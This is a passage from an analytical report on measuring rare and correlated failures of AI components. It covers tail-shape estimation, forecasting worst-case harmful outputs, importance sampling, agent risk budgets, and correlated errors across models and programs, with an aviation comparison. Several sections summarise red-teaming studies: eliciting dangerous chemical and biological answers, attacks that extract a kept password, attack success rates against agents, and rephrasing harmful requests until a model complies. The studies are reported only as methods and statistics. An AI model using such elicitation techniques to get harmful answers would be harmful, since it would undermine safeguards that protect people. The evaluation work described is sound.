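| Shape ξ | Median loss on days above 100 | Average loss on those days | Level exceeded 1 day in 10,000 | Level exceeded 1 day in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 129 | 133 | 190 | 199 |
| 0 | 135 | 150 | 330 | 561 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
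| 1 | 150 | Infinite | 5,050 | 500,050 |

The four operations have medians so similar that a manager who had seen a few bad days could hardly tell them apart, but their one-in-a-million losses differ by a factor of about 2,500.

The average amount above the threshold is the integral of the formula over all y, which is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. At ξ = 1, the integral up to y is σ ln(1 + y/σ), which grows without limit, so the average is infinite. Losses ten times as large are then only ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses adds about the same amount to the average (115 in this example). When ξ is above 1, each tenfold range adds more than the one before. ES is also infinite when ξ is 1 or more, because it averages over the same tail.

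No firm can lose an infinite amount, so in practice the average depends on the limit placed on losses. With ξ at 1, the average excess is about 495 if each excess is limited to a million, and about 841 if the limit is a billion. An analyst who reports a finite ES for such a tail has therefore chosen a limit, knowingly or not, and past losses provide little guidance on where it should be.

### How uncertain the shape is

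*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives a formula for how much data this takes. With n observations above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. If an analyst has 100 such observations and estimates ξ at 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. In the example above, the one-in-a-million loss could then be anywhere from 1,400 to 99,000, even if σ is known exactly.

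Comparing two tails takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ when both values are near zero, an analyst needs about 1,570 observations above the threshold for each tail. If the threshold marks the worst 5%, each tail requires about 31,400 observations overall. A firm that records one total a day would need about 86 years of data with AI and another 86 without.

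Zhou's experiments show that smaller samples can easily mislead. A pilot with 2,000 prompts measured how toxic a language model's answers were with and without random noise in its inputs. The noise seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference in ξ shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

In the larger sample, the estimates of ξ for four models ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2. A value of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for toxicity scores because they lie between 0 and 1. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the heavy tails disappeared. The shape of a tail therefore depends on the scale of measurement, so a light tail in toxicity scores isn't evidence of a light tail in financial losses.

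### Forecasting the worst query

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely a thousand times and harmfully the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to get more information from a test. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful answers even though some of the queries were much more likely than others to produce one.

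The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then assumes that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail (ξ = 0), which means that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to queries rarer than any they tested.

Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The exponent is therefore −2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries, a forecast probability of about 0.2%, and −1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or about 1.7%.

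Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and divided them into small test sets and large sets that represented real use. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one fixed harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value.

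Across a wider range of test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, the share was 72%. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a component look safer than it is.

The average error across these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, although 72% of forecasts were off by less than one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes wrong by a factor of thousands, and users have no obvious way to tell which forecasts are bad.

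The chance of at least one bad answer across a whole operation may matter more than the worst single query. For n queries, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

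In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the worst-query forecast on toxic messages from real users. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They explain that a forecast can fail this way when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the messages come from a particularly effective kind of attack. A test set of 44 messages has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 messages has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary messages. A better forecasting formula would not help if the ordinary messages carry little information about the rare ones.

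Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its worst scores do fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60, but a firm that rents its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it this way.

### Making rare failures more common

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it samples only one answer per query. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without disguising them. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

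| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful out of 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request whose answers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful has a 63% chance of counting toward that figure. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer has the same chance of counting. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and with this many samples even a very accurate judge could inflate the result.

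Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To correct for the alteration, they give each harmful answer x a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model produces x and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of sampled answers.

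Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Then 500 samples from the altered model contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures. In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of direct sampling.

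The correction works only if the altered model produces all the important kinds of failure. If it produces one kind often and another hardly ever, most estimates will leave out the second kind and be too low. Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem with longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms. Their second estimate extrapolates from the altered model back to the original. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

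*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. In its most easily verified tests, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to alter the model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of the two models tested, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The researchers used artificial events, such as certain words appearing in a text, because they needed events whose true probability they could establish independently. Both models were also tiny by current standards, so the result shows that the mathematics can work at these probabilities but is weaker evidence about serious failures in a commercial system.

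A firm can still base a decision on an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 16 if the estimated loss from failures is a thousandth of what the AI saves. Limited access to the model is a bigger obstacle. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's internal weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' needs the full word probabilities from two versions of the model. A firm that uses a vendor's model over the internet would normally have to ask the vendor to run such tests.

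### Agents that take many steps

An agent that places orders or edits files can do damage at any step, and importance sampling becomes harder as the number of steps grows. The correction weight for a whole task is the product of the weights for its steps. If the altered model's probabilities are off by a factor of two at each of 20 steps, the weight can be off by a factor of about a million, so a few samples dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues propose an extension to conversations with several turns, but it also requires a model of how users respond, and they have tested their method only on single answers.

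Schwarzer and Niekum also ran their forecasting experiment on a simple agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grids contain many traps, so a test set of 96 grids includes 0.15 of these on average, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three. Training the agent to be predictable cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and shrank the gap between the agent's worst result and the best possible one by a factor of 3.5. But training the agent just to perform better improved the forecast by a factor of 15. In this setting, training for predictability improved forecasts more than training for performance only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically.

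In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a tail measure to control an agent while it works. Before each step, their system samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action and gives each a risk score. It then averages the highest scores, giving the most weight to the worst. With equal weights, this would be ES. All steps share one risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. If an action would exceed the remaining budget, the system rejects it and tries another.

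On the main benchmark, where attackers try to make the agent misbehave, this reduced the average success rate of one type of attack from 76.9% to 45.2%, and of another from 48.6% to 29.7%. Failures in 30% or 45% of attacks are not rare, and the costs come from fixed rules and a language model's judgement, not from records of actual losses. The experiment therefore tests a defence and doesn't estimate how often an agent causes a disaster in normal use.

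It is also unclear how much the tail measure contributed. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, the first type of attack succeeded more often against three of the four models than it did with no defence. A weaker check should still be better than none, so something else may have changed between the versions.

### When the inputs change

All these estimates apply to the inputs the tester used. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. Jones and colleagues assume there is none, and say they study only the effect of more queries.

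Suppose a firm tests an AI invoice reader on 30,000 invoices, including 300 handwritten ones, and it never fails. If real invoices have the same mix, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Then the firm takes on new customers, and 20% of its invoices are now handwritten. The test included only 300 handwritten invoices, so it can't rule out that the component fails on 1% of them. The bound on the overall failure rate is now 20% of 1%, or 1 in 500, although neither the component nor the test has changed.

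Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this by having another AI model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. In one case, the probability rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the worst version. Testing only one phrasing of each request would have missed this variation.

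Schwarzer and Niekum measured how a shift between test and deployment inputs affects forecasts. In the password experiment, when they took the test messages only from the mildest group and the deployment messages from the other groups, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two sets of inputs can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still produce very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. Checking that new inputs resemble the old ones on average therefore gives little assurance about the worst cases.

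A firm can reduce the problem by drawing its tests from its own past cases, or by running a small trial with real users, as Jones and colleagues suggest. It can also test unusual kinds of input separately, and in larger numbers than their share of traffic would give, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. None of this helps with inputs that appear only because of the AI. For instance, customers may learn which phrases get a chatbot to approve a refund, and records from before the chatbot would not contain those phrases.

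### From a bad output to a loss

Even a perfect estimate of how often a component produces bad outputs does not measure how much harm they cause. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the measured failure probability. It repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus missing refusals, and both of these plus gibberish. The average harm per failure depends heavily on the definition, because a customer who gets gibberish may just ask again, while a harmful answer could lead to an injury.

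Tests like these can help estimate ε, the probability of a bad failure in Perrier's mixture distribution, but they provide almost no information about the size of the resulting loss. If ε is 1 in 100,000, failures add 0.01 to the average loss per use when each causes a loss of 1,000, and 100 when each causes a loss of 10 million.

Even with good figures for losses, an analyst can't safely estimate the expected loss by multiplying the average failure rate by the average amount at stake. Suppose 99% of a firm's cases are worth 50 each, and the AI fails on 1 in 100,000 of them. The other 1% are unusual contracts worth 100,000 each, and the AI fails on 1 in 1,000. The average failure rate is about 1 in 50,000 and the average value about 1,050, so multiplying them gives an expected loss of 0.02 per case. The true figure is 1.00, about 48 times as much, because the AI's failure rate is highest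 on the most valuable cases. Analysts therefore need to break down test results by the value of the case as well as by the type of input.

A firm can estimate how often its checks miss AI errors, without waiting for rare failures, by planting bad outputs in its workflow and counting how many get through. If 15 of 300 planted errors get through, the checks miss about 5%. Combined with a laboratory failure rate of 1 in 100,000, this suggests that about one use in two million leads to an uncaught error. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and staff should not know about the test, or they will be more careful than usual. The estimate also assumes that the checks catch the AI's real errors at least as often as the planted ones, which may be wrong if the AI and the checks share weaknesses.

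## Whether AI components fail together

Tests of a single component can't show how often it fails at the same time as another. When one component is supposed to catch another's errors, how often they fail together can matter more than the failure rate of either.

Suppose one AI system drafts payments, a second one checks them, and each fails on 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 case in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as a type of scanned form that neither can read. The shared cause makes both systems fail on 0.1% of cases. Their other failures (0.9% of cases for each) coincide by chance on another 0.0081%. Both systems therefore fail on about 1 case in 925, although each still fails on only 1% of cases.

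Improving the components then does very little to prevent joint failures. If engineers eliminated every failure except the shared ones, each system would fail only a tenth as often, but both would still fail together on 1 case in 1,000. Adding a third system with the same weakness would help little too, since all three would fail together on about 1 case in 1,000. Removing only the shared cause would reduce joint failures of the two systems to about 1 case in 12,000.

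Shared training data can cause models to fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a rare group of qualified people who may be missing from the data. If the group makes up 1 person in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 people has a 5% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. Training more models on the same sample doesn't solve this, because nothing in the data distinguishes the group.

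Failures can also coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two systems never fail on 90% of cases, and each fails independently on 10% of the rest. Each has an overall failure rate of 1%, but both fail on 1 case in 1,000, ten times the 1 in 10,000 expected from multiplying their overall rates. The same can happen with two clerks, so correlated failures alone don't show that AI has made an operation riskier.

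### Tail dependence

When outcomes are costs or delays, an analyst needs to know whether very bad outcomes coincide. The coefficient of upper tail dependence measures this for two quantities X and Y:

λ = lim P(X > q_X(u) | Y > q_Y(u)) as u approaches 1,

where q_X(u) is the level that X exceeds with probability 1 − u, and q_Y(u) is the same for Y. If λ is 0.25 for picking and delivery times, an extremely slow day in delivery has about a 25% chance of also being an equally rare slow day in picking. If λ is zero, that chance shrinks towards nothing as the days become more extreme.

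*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the Gaussian copula has a λ of zero for every correlation below 1, however strong. Suppose two normal quantities have a correlation of 0.5. When the first is 4 standard deviations above its mean, the second is on average 2 above its own, and would have to exceed that average by 2.3 times its remaining spread to match the first. When the first is 8 above, the second would have to exceed its average by 4.6 times that spread. A match therefore becomes less and less likely as the first quantity gets more extreme.

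A t-copula adds a random factor that multiplies both quantities at once. The factor is usually moderate but occasionally very large, and a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, determines how often that happens (the lower ν is, the more often). When one quantity is extreme, the shared factor is probably large, so the other is often extreme too. The coefficient is

λ = 2 t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

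where ρ is the correlation and t_{ν+1} is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, λ is about 0.25.

The limit describes infinitely rare days, so it helps to calculate the same probability for days a firm might see. Both copulas below have a correlation of 0.5.

| How rare the bad day is | Chance that the second step is equally bad, Gaussian copula | Same chance, t-copula with ν = 4 |
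|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Worst 0.01% | 2% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

If each of two steps has a bad day once in 1,000 days, both will have one on the same day about once in 2,700 years if they are independent, about once in 50 years under the Gaussian copula, and about once in 10 years under the t-copula. Records of ordinary days are little help in choosing between the two copulas because, according to *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012), the two are similar in the centre of the distribution and differ mainly in the tails.

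This is a problem for Perrier's logistics example, which uses a Gaussian copula. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* explains that tail dependence comes from the copula alone, so Perrier's heavy-tailed failure distributions only make each failure larger. His copula results therefore can't show whether AI disasters cluster, and they may understate how bad the worst days are if the failures share a cause.

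An analyst could switch to a t-copula, but few managers could guess its degrees of freedom. It may be easier to model the common cause directly. For example, the analyst could give an outage at the AI vendor its own probability and make every step that uses the vendor fail on the days it occurs. A manager can look up how often the vendor has had outages.

### Programs written independently

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the programs vote on each answer. Software engineers have long hoped to gain reliability this way, and it works best if the programs fail independently.

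Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99% of tests. But programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed at once.

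Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs as programs written by a different company's agent or in a different language.

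One geometric mistake caused much of the overlap. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Simply discarding it would have cut the average to 173. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 must have contained at least two programs that never failed on their own. Among the other 7,000 groups, only 22% had a clean record. (These figures follow from the counts that Ron and colleagues report.)

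The two experiments come close to a comparison between people and AI, because they used the same task and number of tests. They show that both groups make correlated errors, but not which group's errors are more strongly correlated. The number of coincident failures also depends on how reliable the individual programs are, and 27 of the 48 AI programs never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs.

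*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit to voting in a broader study, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On tests of unusual or extreme inputs, the figure was 71.8%, but there were about twice as many of these tests, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

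Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if they had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. A firm that asks one model the same question in five ways should not count the answers as five separate checks.

### Mistakes shared by different models

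*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

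Using models from different companies only slightly reduced the overlap in their errors. Models from the same company agreed on their errors only two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't failure correlations. If two models each err on 10% of questions, independently of each other, both err on 1% of questions, whether or not they choose the same wrong answer. Agreement matters when a firm accepts any answer that both models give. At a 60% agreement rate, the firm would accept a wrong answer on 0.6% of questions, compared with 0.33% if the models picked their wrong answers at random.

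This distinction may also explain an apparent conflict with the finding by Nogueira and colleagues that stronger models' failures were more distinct. Strong models could usually fail on different cases but still tend to choose the same wrong answer when they fail on the same one.

Kim and colleagues don't measure how often people agree on wrong answers. Two people who don't know the answer might also agree more than a third of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In a third dataset, on matching CVs to jobs, they treat human ratings as the correct answers, so the comparison again leaves out human error.

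In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether a firm could use models' writing to find ones that fail more independently. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and, for each pair of models, measured how much shared patterns helped a program compress the answers. To correct for the characters each model used, they compared the results with those for scrambled versions of the same text. They then tested all 703 pairs on ten unrelated benchmarks.

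Pairs that differed more in their writing patterns shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, correlated failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Even the most different pairs therefore failed together more often than chance would predict. The correlation accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, so difference in writing patterns is a weak guide to choosing any particular pair.

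The study's estimate of chance agreement accounts for many models choosing some of the same wrong answers, but not for some questions being harder than others. Part of the remaining correlation may therefore come from difficulty alone. The study compares the models only with each other, not with people.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

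The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors is much weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the answers are yes. Their errors still have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. The models did better than random guessing, so this example doesn't explain their result exactly, but it shows that a correlation near 0.77 can arise without shared flaws.

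The human range comes from earlier work, so it is a fair comparison only if that work calculated errors in the same way on similar questions. In Spiro's own data, the average errors Metaculus forecasters made before ChatGPT in five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the models. Five areas are too few for much confidence, but if the pattern is real, the models may have learned some of their shared errors from people.

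### The dispute over monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled it mathematically in 2021. According to Cohen and colleagues, this model shows that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators who are individually less accurate.

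In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, choosing in random order. Only one candidate is good. An algorithm ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Human recruiters rank the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%, and their errors are independent of each other.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the good candidate 80% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm gets the good candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently assesses the two remaining candidates and picks the good one 62.5% of the time. One of the firms therefore gets the good candidate 81.25% of the time, slightly more often than with the more accurate algorithm. But each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival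 uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises the firm's own chance of getting the good candidate from 41% to 47.5%. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 37.5% to 40%.

The result depends on the recruiters' errors being independent. If both recruiters produced the same ranking, perhaps because they favoured the same universities, they would hire the good candidate only 75% of the time, and the shared algorithm would be better. Applying this argument to a real market therefore requires knowing how strongly human errors are correlated.

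*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how researchers measure correlation between models. It reanalyses the two multiple-choice datasets that Kim and colleagues used, but allows for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess correlation then disappears, and for some pairs of models it becomes slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a question looks hard if all the models get it wrong because of a shared blind spot. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished. It reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, because some of these could answer questions that OpenAI's models tended to get wrong. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible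 account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement without monoculture.

An operation's total losses are the same whether two components fail together because a case is hard or because they share training, but the cause matters when comparing those losses with the baseline. If a case is hard for people too, the old process already had the same joint failures, but if it is hard only for AI, the AI introduced them. Jo and colleagues can't separate these possibilities because they estimate difficulty from AI answers alone. Separating them would require people and AI systems to work on the same cases. Kim and colleagues mention one study, by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do, though similar answers to a creative task are not necessarily errors.

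Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than critics believe. A common objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, some people will find no work at all. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one however many algorithms employers use. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of several independent opinions, but note that one algorithm could combine many others.

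In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interview the quarter of applicants they rank highest. If each firm uses a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% of applicants get no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm picks applicants at random. The number of interviews is the same in both cases, so this doesn't mean that fewer people are hired, only that the interviews go to a smaller group.

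The reply doesn't apply to most operational losses, because their total isn't fixed. If several hospitals' AI systems miss the same kind of tumour, no other patient gains a diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan also compare one algorithm with several, not algorithms with people, so their comparison doesn't show whether replacing people with AI makes errors more correlated.

### What a modeller can assume

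This evidence rules out assuming by default that AI components doing the same task fail independently, even if they come from different companies. It is strongest for code, where programs failed together on the same tests. A firm that wants to assume independence should have to show it for its own components. This may be impossible for extremely rare failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued this about programs written by separate teams.

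None of the studies provides a correlation that an analyst can enter into a scenario model. Benchmarks give every model the same questions, but the steps of a workflow usually involve different tasks. A forecasting model and a warehouse robot might share a vendor, or both struggle with an unusual order, but benchmark scores don't measure either possibility. Benchmarks also leave out causes of joint failure such as outages and faulty updates, and they don't show how serious the components' shared mistakes are.

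A firm can get a better figure by running its own components on the same past cases. In the payments example, 10,000 cases would produce about one joint failure if the two systems were independent, and about 11 if a tenth of their failures had a shared cause. That difference is usually large enough to distinguish independent failures from partly shared ones. If each system failed on only 1 case in 1,000 and a tenth of failures still had a shared cause, the firm would need about ten times as many cases to expect 11 joint failures. Where such tests aren't practical, the analyst can run the scenario model with several values for the fraction of failures with a shared cause and see whether the decision changes.

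The human baseline must also account for shared causes of failure. Two clerks who learned the job from the same manager may overlook the same kind of fraud. If an analyst assumes that a tenth of the AI systems' failures have a shared cause but that the clerks fail independently, the AI systems will appear to fail together about eleven times as often as the clerks, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

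## Real operations compared with and without automation

The best source for a human baseline is an operation that has run both with and without automation. Aviation researchers use radar records to simulate encounters between aircraft, and studies of driverless taxis compare crash reports. A Swedish trial randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI, and a study of a software company followed the same developers before and after they started using AI tools. All four comparisons take their baseline from real work, which wasn't possible for Perrier's hypothetical warehouse.

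### Aircraft collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots when another aircraft gets too close and issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. The original TCAS is rule-based automation, not machine learning. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes its logic as a collection of heuristic rules. TCAS projects the outcomes of a standard climb and a standard descent, and selects a direction. It then projects the effect of each possible advisory in that direction to determine how strong the manoeuvre must be. Other rules strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory as the encounter develops.

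Results for TCAS are therefore weak evidence of how well AI performs. The method used to evaluate TCAS is still useful, because aviation specialists have spent decades working out how to compare an operation with and without an automated component when the worst outcome almost never happens.

Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Even these are rare, so analysts simulate them with an encounter model, which is a probability distribution of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. Kochenderfer (2009) traces these models back to 1984, when the research organisation MITRE built one that covered only vertical motion. That model drew on radar data from 12 US sites and supported the US decision to require TCAS on larger transport aircraft. *Collision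 Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a later model that uses nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States and represents how controllers' instructions make the paths of two aircraft depend on each other.

The analyst draws many encounters from the model and simulates each one with and without the system. The result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system).

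A ratio of 10% means that there are a tenth as many near collisions with the system as without it. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) applies the ratio to pilots who avoid each other by sight, and splits it into two parts. Unresolved risk comes from near collisions that the system failed to prevent. Induced risk comes from near collisions that happen only because the system changed an aircraft's path.

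Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system. With the system, 10 of them still do, and 6 other encounters that would have been harmless also end in an NMAC. The unresolved risk ratio is 1.0%, the induced risk ratio is 0.6%, and the total is 1.6%. The total would be the same if all 16 were unresolved, but the 6 induced cases need a different remedy because the system's own advice caused them. Aviation safety objectives for such systems set separate upper limits for the two kinds of risk.

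A firm that can run its old and new processes on the same cases could sort AI losses in the same way. An invoice that both the clerk and the AI get wrong is an unresolved error, and one that only the AI gets wrong is an induced error. Comparing overall error rates would not distinguish the two types.

Published risk ratios for TCAS are low. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft has it, a risk ratio of about 12.5%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters and found risk ratios of 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1 when both aircraft respond to their advisories.

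As airspace became busier, TCAS began to give too many alerts, and its complicated rules made it hard to adapt to new kinds of aircraft. Its successor, ACAS X, uses logic that engineers compute in advance by optimising against a probabilistic model of an encounter. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X makes a near mid-air collision (NMAC) 17% to 54% less likely than TCAS does, depending on the set of encounters. These figures measure the improvement over the older automation, not over having no automation. A firm that replaces one AI system with another faces the same choice between the old system and no system as the baseline.

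### What pilots and controllers add

The ratio of about 1.6% assumes that both crews follow their TCAS advisories. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had issued one crew an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead, so both aircraft descended. TCAS can reverse its advisories when this happens, but it did not do so in time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory treats this as a general type of failure, in which one crew flies against its advisory and the system is too slow to reverse.

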